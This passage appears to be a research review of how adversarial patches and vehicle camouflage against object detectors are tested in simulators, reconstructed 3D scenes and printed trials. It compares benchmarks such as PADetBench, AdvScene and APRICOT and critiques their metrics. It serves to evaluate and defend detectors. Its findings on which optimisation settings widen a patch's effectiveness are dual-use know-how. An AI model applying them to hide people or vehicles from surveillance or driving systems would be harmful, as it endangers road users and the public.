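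Such differences can determine whether a detector finds an object. In the 2017 drive-past videos, Faster R-CNN found distant stop signs against trees but not against open sky. The effect of a small camera shift could therefore be mistaken for the effect of a patch.

CARLA, a driving simulator built on the game engine Unreal Engine 4, lets the tester choose a town, a vehicle, the weather, and the positions of the sun and the camera. The tester renders a set of images, changes the pattern on the vehicle by swapping its texture file, and renders the set again. Only the pattern has changed, so any difference in detections must come from it.

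### PADetBench: 23 attacks and 48 detectors

Lian and colleagues used CARLA to compare 23 published attacks: eight on vehicles, twelve on people and three on traffic signs. For vehicles and people, they rendered 7,200 images per attack, one for every combination of three object models, ten weather conditions, two camera elevations, eight compass directions, five distances and three locations. They also rendered the same scenes with nothing on the object and with random noise on it. They tested the attacks on 48 detectors: 25 single-pass convolutional models, 15 two-stage convolutional models and eight transformer-based models. All were trained on MS-COCO, so differences in training images explain little of the results.

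The main metric is recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lian and colleagues prefer it to average precision because one minus recall is simply the share of objects missed. What they call ASR is the relative fall in recall:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=1-\frac{R_{\text{attack}}}{R_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here R is recall, measured with the pattern and with nothing added. A fall in recall from 80% to 40% gives an ASR of 50%, and ASR is negative if the detector finds more objects with the pattern than without it. The table gives vehicle recall in percent for seven of the detectors and three of the attacks. ACTIVE and CAMOU are patterns for the surface of a vehicle. 3D²Fool was designed to mislead models that estimate depth, so using it on detectors tests transfer from a different task.

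| Detector | Nothing added | Random noise | ACTIVE | CAMOU | 3D²Fool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 84.6 | 47.9 | 26.8 | 33.7 | 75.2 |
| DETR | 74.6 | 32.8 | 23.2 | 23.4 | 36.9 |
| VarifocalNet | 97.7 | 80.2 | 48.6 | 46.6 | 86.6 |
| RepPoints | 97.8 | 90.3 | 59.5 | 88.3 | 94.5 |
| YOLOv8 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 90.3 | 88.5 | 96.5 |
| YOLOv5 | 97.5 | 97.9 | 96.7 | 98.5 | 97.2 |
| DDQ | 98.3 | 97.6 | 97.2 | 98.3 | 97.4 |

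ACTIVE was the strongest vehicle attack overall, while others did not reach an ASR of 20%. EfficientNet, the YOLO models, RTMDet and the transformer-based DDQ were the most robust detectors. Accuracy on clean images was a poor guide to robustness. RepPoints, YOLOv5 and DDQ all found about 98% of the unaltered vehicles, but under ACTIVE, recall was 60% for RepPoints and 97% for both YOLOv5 and DDQ.

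The attacks look less effective when compared with random noise. On Faster R-CNN, ACTIVE had an ASR of 68%, but noise alone reached 43%. Five of the eight vehicle patterns left Faster R-CNN with higher recall than noise did, so on this detector they were worse than an unoptimised pattern. Lian and colleagues rendered this control but calculated ASR against the clean images, so their ASR figures don't subtract the effect of noise. The aerial tests by Shrestha and colleagues had similar results.

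The ranking of detectors also may not generalise to other attacks. Lian and colleagues suggest that attacks have lagged behind the newest detectors. The benchmark tests patterns that other researchers had already optimised against particular, often older, models. A detector can therefore rank well because it is robust or because it differs from those models. Distinguishing between these explanations would require new attacks optimised against YOLOv5 and DDQ themselves.

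Recall also has a weakness, because standard evaluation code can count boxes with low confidence scores. The paper describes the 50 in its metric, mAR50, as a confidence threshold, but in that code it is the IoU that a box must reach. YOLOv5's recall barely moved under ACTIVE, while its average precision fell from 88.6% to 74.4%. Noise alone lowered average precision to 76.0%, so the optimised part of the pattern accounts for less than two percentage points of the fall.

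An overall average can hide the camera elevations at which a pattern works. In a separate set of 100 images that varied only the camera's elevation, ACTIVE cut YOLOv5's recall from 100% to 74%, while noise left it at 100%. The same detector looks almost immune in the table above, which averages over 7,200 images.

Test conditions also explain part of the gap between this benchmark's results and those in the original papers. When Lian and colleagues left out rain, snow, fog, night and long distances, they came within about a point of the published results for ACTIVE on YOLOv7, a score of 41 compared with 93 for an unaltered vehicle. Over the full range of conditions, average precision was 76% with ACTIVE and 91% for an unaltered vehicle. The paper doesn't name the metric used in the easier test, so the comparison is rough. But the unaltered vehicle scored about the same in both tests, which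 suggests that the harder conditions reduced the pattern's effect much more than the detector's accuracy.

### Flat patches and full-surface patterns

Attacks on people did much worse than attacks on vehicles. Ten of them had a median ASR of between 0% and 7% across the 48 detectors, and some values for single detectors were negative. Lian and colleagues suggest this may be because the attacks were made for different target classes, and because the stronger vehicle attacks accounted for the object's 3D shape, whereas most attacks on people are flat patches.

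A pattern that covers an object's whole surface has an advantage over a flat patch because some part of it always faces the camera. A flat patch seen at an angle θ from head-on keeps only cos θ of its head-on width, which is half at 60 degrees and about a sixth at 80 degrees, and it is out of sight past 90 degrees.

Lian and colleagues tested the same patterns with front-only and full coverage. CornerNet found the person in 87% of images when nothing was added. With AdvTexture, a repeating pattern meant for clothing, it found the person in 81% of images with front-only coverage and 74% with full coverage. With AdvPatch, a well-known square patch, it did so in 85% and 82%. VarifocalNet found the person in 77% of images with random noise, and none of the three patterns lowered detection below that with front-only coverage. The paper does not state how much of the body the noise covered, so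 the noise can't be treated as a size-matched control.

Because the front-only versions were so weak, the main benchmark spreads the people patches over the whole surface. Even AdvTexture's median of 7% therefore required covering a much larger area than one printed sheet would.

This problem is worse for vehicle patterns. The colours of a 3D vehicle model come from a flat image, called a UV texture, which the software wraps round the body. Optimising the whole texture is like repainting the car, so the attack's success rate is weak evidence of how well a sticker on one door would work.

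In *Universal Multi-view Black-box Attack against Object Detectors via Layout Optimization*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024) arranged between 5 and 15 stickers around a vehicle and searched for the layout that hid it from the most directions. They compared their layout with earlier vehicle patterns over 176 rendered views, about two degrees apart, at a confidence threshold of 0.5. The table shows the percentage of views in which two of their four detectors found the vehicle.

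| Pattern | YOLOv5x | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 88 | 100 |
| Black and white blocks | 62 | 90 |
| CAMOU | 4 | 93 |
| FCA, over the full surface | 45 | 36 |
| CAC, over the full surface | 10 | 46 |
| Stickers made from published patches | 3 | 41 |

FCA and CAC transferred better than the other earlier patterns to the two-stage detectors, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence for covering the full surface. But the stickers matched or beat FCA and CAC on most detectors without being one continuous pattern, so having adversarial content on every side may matter more than covering every panel.

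However, the stickers had an advantage because the search scored each layout on the same 176 views reported in the results table. Wang and colleagues then moved the vehicle into Unreal Engine, where a camera on a circular rail recorded 300 frames against a different background. The stickers had lowered detection by an average of 74 percentage points across the four detectors in the first test, but they lowered it by about 31 points in Unreal Engine. The effect of the black and white blocks also shrank, from 24 points to 11.

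Even with stickers on every side of the vehicle, the attack's success depended on the vehicle's heading. Wang and colleagues sorted the rendered views into eight groups by heading. The detector found less than 20% of the vehicles in five groups, but 47% in the southeast group. They suggest that the vehicle's outline is easier to recognise from the directions where the attack did worst.

Two simulations can also give nearly opposite results for the same pattern. YOLOv5x detected only 4% of vehicles with CAMOU in this test, while YOLOv5 had a recall of 98.5% with CAMOU in PADetBench. The tests differ in detector version, vehicle models, renderer and treatment of low-scoring boxes, and neither paper isolates which of these is responsible. Simulated success rates therefore need to be reported with their full set-up, just as outdoor ones do.

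### From an invented street to a real one

Artists and programmers made everything in CARLA, including the cars, the road surface and the lighting. Lian and colleagues support its realism with a small quiz in which readers try to pick out the simulated images from a set that is entirely simulated. The quiz shows that people may mistake the images for photographs, but detectors react to details that people ignore, so a pattern that makes a detector fail in simulation may not do so in real images.

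In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) make this objection from the attacker's side, arguing that patterns optimised in CARLA become tuned to simulated images and work less well in real ones. They also object to optimising for average success, as EOT does. Two patterns might each fail in a tenth of all views, one at random and the other in every view from the rear left. Their averages are the same, but a car approaching from the rear left would always detect a vehicle with the second pattern and usually miss one with the first. Lou and colleagues therefore search for the conditions in which their vehicle camouflage does worst and optimise it further on those. They report that their method lowered average precision by a further 6.1% in physical tests compared with the best earlier method.

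Their alternative to CARLA is 3D Gaussian splatting, which builds a scene from ordinary photographs. The scene consists of a very large number of soft, semi-transparent blobs, each with a colour and an opacity. The shape of a blob is

$$g(\mathbf{x})=\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^{T}\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})\right)$$

where **x** is a point in space, μ is the centre of the blob and Σ sets how far it stretches in each direction. The value is 1 at the centre and fades towards 0. To make an image, the software projects the blobs onto the picture plane and blends them according to their opacity. It adjusts them until the images it renders match the photographs, and it can then render the scene from positions where nobody took a photograph.

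In the method's standard form, a blob can change colour with the viewing direction, which helps to reproduce reflections. Lou and colleagues found that an optimiser can use this to give the vehicle a different pattern for each view, which is impossible with a printed or painted pattern. They therefore separated the colour of the surface from the light falling on it.

### How AdvScene maps an operational envelope

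Yuan and Zhang's *AdvScene* (May 2026) uses reconstructed scenes to evaluate patches instead of making them. Its four-step procedure starts with a finished patch and tests where in a real scene it works.

The tester photographs the scene from many positions with no patch present, and the software turns these photographs into a clean model made of Gaussians.

The tester then picks one view, called the anchor, and uses an existing attack method to make a patch for it. By default the patch covers 20% of the target object. The patch then stays fixed, as a printed one would.

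The third step puts the patch into the 3D model, which is difficult because only the anchor image shows what the patched object looks like. Many different arrangements of blobs would reproduce that image. One of them is a coloured film floating in front of the object, which looks right from the anchor and wrong from everywhere else. Yuan and Zhang handle this with two sets of blobs. They recolour the existing blobs on the object's surface without moving them, and they add many small new ones that can carry the fine detail of the pattern. Inside the patch area, the software minimises the average colour error

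$$L_{\text{patch}}=\frac{\sum_{p}M(p)\,\lVert I(p)-I^{\star}(p)\rVert_{1}}{\sum_{p}M(p)}$$

where p is a pixel, M is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it, I is the rendered image and I* is the anchor image with the patch. Further terms penalise any change to the rest of the scene, both in the anchor view and in other views. The software also fits a flat plane to the front of the object and keeps the new blobs close to it.

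An ablation, in which the researchers switched off one component at a time, shows that a good match in the anchor view is not enough. Without the new blobs, the colour error in the patch area rose from 0.127 to 0.333. Without the rule that ties the blobs to the surface, the patch looked slightly better from the anchor view, with the colour error falling from 0.127 to 0.115, but it sat less accurately on the object, with the depth error in other views rising from 0.124 to 0.135.

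In the last step, the software renders the scene with and without the patch under changes to nine camera variables. Three turn the camera (yaw, pitch and roll), three move it round or away from the object (azimuth, elevation and distance), and three change the zoom or shift the image sideways or vertically. Each variable takes 91 values with three noisy versions of each, which makes 9 × 91 × 3 = 2,457 views per scene. The operational envelope is then

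$$\mathcal{E}=\{\theta\in\Theta \mid S(\theta)=1\}$$

where θ is one viewing condition, Θ is the set of conditions tested, and S(θ) is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails.

The 2,457 views change nine variables one at a time, with the others held at their anchor values, so they do not test combinations of changes. A patch might remain effective at a longer distance or at an oblique angle but fail when both occur together, as they often do on a road, and these sweeps would not reveal that failure.

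### The check against printed patches

A reconstruction is only useful if patches succeed and fail in it as they do in reality. Yuan and Zhang tested this in seven scenes, each with a single target: three road signs, a laptop, a book, a binder and an envelope. They printed each patch, stuck it on the object and photographed it from different positions, taking an average of about 305 images per scene. They then estimated the camera's position for each photograph and rendered the reconstructed scene from there.

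They also built a baseline for ordinary pasting, which warped the flat patch to fit each view and pasted it onto the clean render, so the patch and background were the same. An attack succeeded if the victim detector returned the attacker's chosen label, and the table gives the attack success rate (ASR) as a percentage of all images in each range.

| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | AdvScene | Pasted baseline |
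|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57 | 58.55 | 50.02 |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22 | 31.71 | 57.66 |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19 | 0.00 | 59.85 |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71 | 63.74 | 44.47 |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96 | 53.40 | 47.19 |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89 | 61.63 | 55.60 |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70 | 42.17 | 13.89 |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24 | 34.79 | 8.33 |
| All images | All | 45.26 | 45.96 | 51.72 |

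The difference is most striking in the third row, where the camera was close to the object and more than 45 degrees off head-on. The printed patch almost never worked there, while the pasted version worked in 59.85% of images. Yuan and Zhang explain that pasting can preserve a frontal appearance that a real patch loses when the camera sees it from the side. A tester relying on pasted images would have greatly overestimated the threat at this position.

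*AdvScene* reports 99.30% overall consistency with the printed patches, compared with 93.54% for the baseline. Consistency is 100 minus the gap between two success rates, and the overall rates of 45.26% and 45.96% differ by 0.70 points. But errors in opposite directions cancel in an overall rate. *AdvScene*'s success rate was 4 points too low for close, nearly head-on views and 5 points too low for oblique views at 1 to 3 metres, but 17 points too high for head-on views beyond 3 metres.

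Weighting the eight ranges equally gives a fairer summary, with an average error of 6.3 points for *AdvScene* and 19.0 for the baseline. *AdvScene*'s advantage is mostly in close views. In both ranges beyond 3 metres, the pasted baseline was closer to the printed result. It underestimated the patch's effect by 11 to 12 points, while *AdvScene* overestimated it by 15 to 17. Yuan and Zhang suspect that small errors in the reconstruction or the camera position matter more when the target covers few pixels, so they base their later conclusions on near and medium distances. The check does not support conclusions about a car that has to recognise a sign from 30 metres away.

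Even when the rates match within one range, the printed and rendered patches may not have fooled the model in the same images. If the printed patch fooled it in one half of the images and the rendered patch in the other half, consistency would be 100%. Every photograph in this test has a rendered counterpart, so the researchers could have counted how often the patch had the same result in both.

At 1 to 3 metres, the printed patch did best at angles beyond 45 degrees, with a rate of 66.89%, which doesn't fit the simple account that oblique views weaken the patch. A plausible reason is that the angle ranges contain different mixtures of the seven objects, so one easy target could dominate a range. Without the counts for each object, the effect of angle is hard to separate from the effect of the object.

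The largest gap in the check is that Yuan and Zhang used a classifier, the Vision Transformer (ViT), both to make the patches and to test them. Results on a classifier need not hold for a detector, as the altered stop signs of 2017 showed. The check supports using renders in place of photographs when the attacked model is ViT. The detector results below depend on the assumption that YOLOv8 also responds to renders and photographs in the same way.

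### Where patches worked in the reconstructed scenes

The large-scale tests cover 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of images showing everyday objects from all sides, and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs from Waymo. For the attacks on detectors, Yuan and Zhang report attack gain but did not test a control patch, so part of the gain may come simply from covering a fifth of the object.

An attack's success in the anchor view poorly predicted its success in other views. Attacks that aimed for a specific label worked best near the anchor and weakened quickly as the camera moved. Attacks that only had to remove the correct label or make the object disappear worked over a wider range, but their gain also fell with larger changes in angle and distance. Rolling the camera mattered least, because the patch keeps its size and shape in the image. Zooming in helped the attack up to a point, because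 it gave the pattern more pixels.

Larger patches worked more often than smaller ones, but both failed at long distances and oblique angles. Round and square patches performed about equally.

In the driving scenes, the envelope was lopsided because a car passes a roadside sign on one side, so the anchor view is already at an angle. Moving the camera one way gives a more head-on view of the sign, while moving it the other way makes the sign look narrower or pushes it to the edge of the frame. The gain also fell faster than it did around the everyday objects, because the signs were smaller and the backgrounds more complex. A test that varies the angle evenly around a head-on view would misrepresent the views from a passing car.

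With the same scenes and camera positions, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, differed in the size of the gain and in which camera changes reduced it. Yuan and Zhang suggest, but did not test, that disturbed texture near the sign may affect YOLOv8 more because it makes many local predictions across the image, while RT-DETR may rely on the surroundings because it combines information from the whole image. Two detectors that fail equally often in the anchor view can fail in different places once the camera moves, so an envelope measured on one may not apply to the other.

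A patch's success depends on the setting as well as the detector. In a further test on CO3D, Yuan and Zhang made a patch for an object in one scene and moved it to an object of the same kind in another scene, for example from one book to a different book. The classifier then returned the attacker's label only slightly more often than it did without a patch. This result applies to patches made from a single view and aimed at one label. The pedestrian patches tested on pasted images were made from hundreds of photographs and often worked on new ones.

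The lighting and weather were fixed in all of these scenes, and nothing moved. Yuan and Zhang list shadows, motion blur, reflections and printing faults among the factors they left out. CARLA can vary the sun and rain, but only in invented streets. R-PGA is designed to combine reconstruction with varied conditions by relighting a reconstructed vehicle and generating a background to match.

### What widened the envelope and what did not

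Because the scene and the embedding stay fixed, *AdvScene* can also compare ways of making a patch. Yuan and Zhang made several patch versions for the same CO3D scenes, changing one part of the optimisation at a time, and measured each version over the same views. Every attack in this comparison was meant to make a classifier output a particular label.

EOT had by far the largest effect. Without it, a patch had almost no success outside the anchor view. Weak EOT, with rotations of up to 5 degrees and scale changes of up to 5%, helped only slightly. Strong EOT, with rotations of up to 20 degrees and scales from 0.7 to 1.25, widened the envelope substantially. Increasing the ranges further, to 30 degrees and scales from 0.6 to 1.4, brought no consistent improvement. The simulated changes apparently have to cover the range of views the camera will capture, but extending them further adds little.

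Most of the benefit came from the geometric changes, which include rotation, perspective, scale and position. A patch optimised with these alone did about as well across viewing angles as one optimised with the full set. Patches optimised only with blur, noise and compression, or only with reduced camera resolution, had success rates close to zero in most views. The full set did better than geometry alone when the distance changed. Reporting the use of EOT is therefore not very informative unless the paper also gives the types of change and their ranges.

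Increasing the weight of the penalty for abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels (TV) slightly raised success near the best distance and the anchor angle, but the patch still failed in the same places. Limiting the pattern's overall strength hardly changed the envelope, so a less conspicuous patch was not noticeably weaker in these tests.

The penalty for unprintable colours (NPS) also had no systematic effect, even when Yuan and Zhang raised its weight from zero to five times the default. They conclude that it makes a patch easier to print without widening its envelope. But they compared rendered patches, which take their colours from the digital file, so even colours that no printer could reproduce appeared in the scene as designed. The test can show that the penalty does little to reduce a patch's effectiveness. Finding out whether the penalty helps requires printing patches made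 with and without it and photographing both.

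## Printed patches photographed at set distances, angles and light levels

A printed trial includes effects that a render leaves out, such as the printer's colours, glare from the paper and the camera's processing. But it is slow, because someone has to move the patch, the camera or the lamp for each new viewing condition. According to the review of earlier work in *AdvScene*, most studies report results for only a few viewpoints or distances, and some give no success rate for the printed patch.

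### Success shown on video

Early attacks on detectors targeted stop signs, which all look alike. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) targeted people instead. Their patch is a sheet about 40 centimetres square that a person holds in front of the body to hide from YOLOv2.

Thys and colleagues took all their measurements with patches pasted into images. They treated YOLOv2's own boxes on the clean INRIA test images as the true ones, so recall without a patch is 100% by definition. At a confidence threshold of 0.4, YOLOv2 detected 26% of the people with the best patch and 87% with a patch of random noise, so the best patch lowered recall by about 61 percentage points more than noise did.

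The paper includes stills of the printed patch and links to a demonstration video. It reports that the patch "seems to work quite well" and that the person has to hold it in the right position, but it gives no success rate, distance or number of frames. The footage shows that the printed patch can hide a person from YOLOv2, but not how often it fails, because whoever films a demonstration chooses where to stand and which footage to keep. The paper suggests that security systems with similar detectors might be vulnerable, but notes that the patches transfer poorly to Faster R-CNN.

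Many later papers kept this format. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), Bagley, Meakin and colleagues complain that physical tests often present isolated successes, which hide a patch's limits.

*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) lists every condition in its pilot test of one printed patch, which makes even such a small trial more useful. The pilot had four conditions, with the camera 40 to 54 centimetres away. Without the patch, YOLOv5 found the bottle with a score above 0.90. With the patch, it returned "chair" at 0.59 and, from a slight angle, "TV monitor" at 0.35. On two other bottles it returned "bottle" at 0.41 and 0.81, but put the box in the wrong place. The patch succeeded in all four conditions if a correct detection requires a correctly placed box, but in only three if it requires just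 the label "bottle" at a threshold of 0.5.

### APRICOT: a thousand photographs by twenty people

In *APRICOT* (2019), Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues at MITRE, an American research organisation, published photographs of printed patches for anyone to run through a detector. They made 60 patches for creating attacks, in which the detector reports an object that isn't there. They made one round and one square patch for each combination of ten classes, such as apple, cat and person, and three detectors: Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet, which is a single-pass detector like SSD.

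Twenty volunteers each received three patches, printed about 25 centimetres wide on matte card. They photographed the patches with phones in at least five public places, indoors and outdoors, and chose their own distances and angles. This produced 1,011 photographs, between 10 and 42 of each patch.

Annotators drew a box around every patch and recorded its shape and whether the card was bent, which it was in about a quarter of the photographs. Nobody had measured the camera angle when the photographs were taken, so three annotators judged it by eye as under 5 degrees, 5 to 45 degrees or over 45 degrees. All three agreed on about 70% of the images. *Segment and Complete* (2021) later added pixel-level outlines of the patches and more accurate boxes.

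A creating attack doesn't hide an object, so Braunegg and colleagues used a different rule for success. A patch succeeds if the detector returns a box that scores above 0.30 and overlaps the patch with an IoU of at least 0.10. They set the overlap threshold low because a patch often triggers many small boxes. They also ignored any box more than twice the size of the patch, so that a patch lying on a bench doesn't count as a success when the detector finds the bench.

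Angle mattered only moderately within the range that the volunteers photographed often. Faster R-CNN returned the intended class for 21% of its own patches when they were nearly head-on and 16% when they were angled. Braunegg and colleagues also report that severely angled patches most often caused false detections, counting detections of any class. But that finding is based on only 15 photographs, and the highest rate based on more than one photograph is seven successes in nine.

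### How much a patch loses in print

Braunegg and colleagues also pasted each patch into 15 ordinary photographs to measure the loss. The table gives the success rate on the detector each patch was optimised against, as a percentage of all its images.

| Detector | Intended class, pasted | Intended class, printed | Any class, pasted | Any class, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50 | 17 | 89 | 43 |
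| SSD | 23 | 6 | 70 | 20 |
| RetinaNet | 39 | 3 | 78 | 29 |

Printing also changed which detector was easiest to fool. Patches optimised against SSD produced the intended class 23% of the time on SSD and 8% on Faster R-CNN when pasted, but 6% on SSD and 14% on Faster R-CNN when printed.

The table overstates how much printing weakens the patches, because the pasted patches were much larger, covering 5% to 25% of the image while a typical printed patch covered about 2%. The paper also gives results for patches that cover less than a tenth of the image, which includes 947 of the 1,011 photographs. Among these, pasted patches produced the intended class in 7%, 3% and 5% of images on the three detectors, and printed ones in 15%, 1% and 1%. Size therefore explains most of the gap for the intended class. A clear gap remains for false detections of any class, which occurred in 80%, 53% and 61% of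 images with pasted patches and 41%, 14% and 27% with printed ones. This comparison still favours the pasted patches, since none of them covered less than 5% of the image.

Another weakness of the any-class rates is that they partly reflect responses to a bright square or disc. The detectors often labelled square patches "kite", "TV" or "book", and round ones "umbrella", "frisbee" or "doughnut". Nobody photographed a plain printed square for comparison. In a separate experiment, Braunegg and colleagues trained a detector to find the patches. Its average precision was 93.6% when trained on patches of random noise and 94.3% when trained on adversarial patches. They conclude that shape, colour and texture were enough to detect the patches.

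*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (Biton, Shams and colleagues, 2025) compared digital and printed versions of the same patch on the same object, using five objects, two detectors and a camera half a metre away. The average confidence score was 0.97 with no patch, 0.66 with the patch pasted into the image and 0.90 with the patch printed on an industrial printer, so printing removed about three-quarters of the patch's effect on confidence.

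However, these patches were weak to begin with. At a threshold of 0.5, the pasted versions would have hidden the object in two of the ten object-detector pairs, and the printed ones in none. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how much effectiveness a stronger patch would lose when printed.

Biton and colleagues also photographed an unchanging laboratory scene every 30 seconds with three cameras. On average, 78% of the pixels changed from one photograph to the next. They report that 99% of pixels differ between a pasted patch and its printed copy, but that figure means less because most pixels also differ between photographs of an unchanging scene. This variation is also a reason to photograph each viewing condition more than once.

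### Brightness and colour of the light

APRICOT's volunteers worked in many kinds of light, but the dataset includes no light measurements. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) instead varied the light on a single indoor scene containing a bottle, a cup, a potted plant in a vase, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. A webcam recorded the scene under a colour-changing lamp.

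They printed two kinds of patch on ordinary paper. The global patch, tested on YOLOv3, is meant to suppress detections from anywhere in the scene, and they scored it by mAP over all objects. The local patch, tested on YOLOv5, has to overlap the object it hides, and they scored it by that object's average confidence score. They then tried to reproduce the physical changes digitally.

They varied the light between 4 and 61 lux with the camera's exposure fixed. The pasted global patch worked equally well over the whole range. The printed one worked in dim light, but at the bright end mAP returned to its level without a patch because overexposure turned parts of the image white. A camera that adjusts its own exposure might still capture the pattern at that light level. All of these levels are low compared with those in Biton and colleagues' light tests, which started at 100 lux.

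The local patch gave contradictory results. The table shows the average confidence score for three of the objects with the patch attached, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

| Light (lux) | Picture of a person | Bottle | Tennis racket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 15 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| 35 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| 61 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.71 |

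More light helped the attack on the person and the bottle but stopped it from working on the racket. Schack and colleagues suggest that bright spots may have affected the local patch less, and call for further tests. They report scores without a patch only under normal lighting, where the racket scored 0.92. At 6 lux the detector might have missed the racket anyway, so the score of zero there is weak evidence that the patch worked. Darkness can't explain the person's results in the same way, because better light should make the picture easier to detect.

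The paper's best-known figure, a discrepancy of up to 64% between real and digital changes, comes from its test of coloured light. Schack and colleagues lit the scene with a coloured lamp and measured an mAP of 0.40 with the global patch present. They then took a photograph of the scene in natural light and adjusted its hue, brightness, contrast and saturation to match the coloured scene as closely as possible. The mAP on this imitation was only 0.14, a gap of 26 points, or roughly 64% of the real value, so the imitation made the patch look much stronger than it was.

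The 64% comes from one example and depends on how good the imitation was. A small neural network trained on 23 photographs of the scene chose the four adjustments, and the adjusted images did not match the real ones well. Schack and colleagues conclude that colour adjustments to a whole image cannot fully reproduce the effect of a coloured lamp, which is plausible because materials reflect coloured light differently. A renderer that models the lamp and the surfaces might come closer.

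Hue also affected the printed and pasted versions of the global patch differently. The printed patch failed under light with a hue between 200 and 300 degrees on the colour wheel, roughly blue to violet. When Schack and colleagues digitally shifted only the hue of the image, the pasted patch weakened slightly between 150 and 200 degrees and worked elsewhere. Digital testing alone would have missed the colours that defeat the printed patch.

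A report of a colour test should include the brightness and saturation of the scene as well as the hue of the lamp. With the local patch, the person scored 0.60 under a lamp set to a hue of 42 degrees and 0.31 at 43 degrees, while the bottle's score fell from 0.35 to zero. A one-degree change in hue is unlikely to have caused these drops, and the lamp also changed the scene's brightness and saturation.

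Biton and colleagues tested brighter rooms, using a projector instead of a print. Their method, PAPLA, projects a pattern onto the object, photographs it and adjusts the pattern according to the detector's response. Their main test used a 33-centimetre model car and every combination of three projectors, three light levels, three distances and three camera angles, for a total of 81 runs. YOLOv3's confidence score fell by a median of 13% at 100 lux, 11% at 200 and 9% at 400.

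PAPLA concludes that its method is robust to room light because the differences between light levels were not statistically significant (p = 0.33). That conclusion is too strong. Results varied so much between runs that the test could easily have missed a real effect, and the medians fell as the room got brighter. PAPLA also optimised a new pattern in each run, so it tested whether the method could find a pattern for each light level, which is easier than making one fixed pattern work at all of them.

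The colour of the surface had a clearer effect. Averaged over three runs, the projected pattern cut Faster R-CNN's confidence score by 100% on white, light grey and yellow cups, 78% on a green cup, 46% on an orange one and 45% on a blue one. This effect applies to projections, because a coloured surface absorbs part of the projected light, but not to opaque stickers, which cover the surface.

Some of the effect may come simply from shining a bright light on a cup. Biton and colleagues do not report a control with an unoptimised projection. However, they say that in laboratory runs the confidence score started high and fell as the pattern improved, which suggests that light alone was not enough.

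Outdoors, they projected patterns onto a parked car and a stop sign. YOLOv4's score fell from 0.95 to zero for the car and from 0.95 to 0.39 for the sign. Both lower scores come from the last round of optimisation. Scores fluctuated between rounds, so the final pattern might have produced a different score in another photograph.

### Turning the patch and changing its size

Schack and colleagues also turned the patches on their stand-in scene with the camera fixed. The global patch still worked when tilted up, down or sideways by as much as about 40 degrees. It failed when rotated more than 20 degrees about the third axis, apparently the camera's line of sight, like a picture hanging crooked. This is surprising because the optimisation had included rotations. In *AdvScene*'s reconstructed scenes, rolling the camera had less effect than any other change.

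Turning the local patch in opposite directions gave different results. The cup scored 0.14 with the patch turned 60 degrees one way about its y axis and 0.66 with it turned 60 degrees the other way. A trial that tests only one side and assumes the other is the same could be badly wrong.

These tests isolate the effect of the patch's angle because the object stayed still. In a real encounter the camera moves, so the detector's view of the object changes too. A cup seen from above, for example, may be harder to recognise even without a patch.

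Larger patches lowered detection scores more. The picture of a person scored 0.70 with no patch, 0.68 with a 4-centimetre patch and zero with an 11-centimetre patch. Because larger patches also hide more of the object, Schack and colleagues repeated the size test with a patch of random noise. They accepted a result only if the score with noise was at least 0.3 higher than with the adversarial patch. They can only have applied this rule where the attack had a large effect, since at 4 centimetres it would have required a score of 0.98 with noise. They do not report the noise scores, so readers can't work out how much of each drop came from covering the object.

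The tennis racket needed a larger patch than the other objects. Schack and colleagues suggest that the detector's training data may explain this, because rackets appear in it about 5,000 times and people more than 250,000 times. But the test used only one racket in one scene, so the racket's shape or size could also explain the result.

### Cardboard figures and a screen

A living person makes a poor test target because posture and clothing change from one patch to the next. Someone also has to reprint each patch and attach it in exactly the same place. In a laboratory with controlled lighting, Bagley and colleagues replaced the person with life-sized cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities and the printed patch with a flat screen, so they could switch patches without moving anything.

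They compared superpixel patches, which consist of small areas of uniform colour, with the patch by Thys and colleagues. Uniform areas should remain visible at a distance better than fine texture. They filmed the figures from 2 to 9 metres, from 45 degrees left to 45 degrees right, and from 20 degrees below to 20 degrees above. For each patch, they averaged the highest detection score from each frame. They also filmed a black screen and a screen of random noise as controls.

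The superpixel patches gave lower scores than the older patch at most distances and angles. This agrees with the results for pasted patches on INRIA, where YOLOv2's average precision was 16% with the better superpixel patch, 25% with the older patch and 92% with noise.

But the scores did not change smoothly. As distance increased, the figures became harder to detect even without a patch, and the patches generally had less effect, but some curves had large spikes. Bagley and colleagues expected the attack to be strongest head-on and to weaken steadily towards the sides. They write that this was "roughly true and not consistently so". The patches still worked well at some extreme angles.

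They call the performance of physical attacks erratic and suggest that the camera's processing and the ambient light may contribute, although the laboratory was meant to keep the light constant. Because scores can jump between neighbouring distances, a smaller study that tests only three may happen to pick the ones where the score spikes.

The protocol is well suited to ranking patches because every patch gets the same target, position and light, but it is less suited to estimating how well a printed patch hides a person. A screen emits light and avoids the printer's colour errors, so the test leaves out part of the digital-to-physical gap. A cut-out also looks narrower as the camera moves to the side. At 45 degrees it appears 71% as wide as it does from the front, whereas a person remains recognisable in profile.

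Bagley and colleagues then tried one superpixel patch and the older patch on real people who turned, moved and stretched. They report partial success for both, and write in a caption that the patches failed in most cases with movement or rotation. They could not compare the two patches directly because the people did not repeat their poses exactly.

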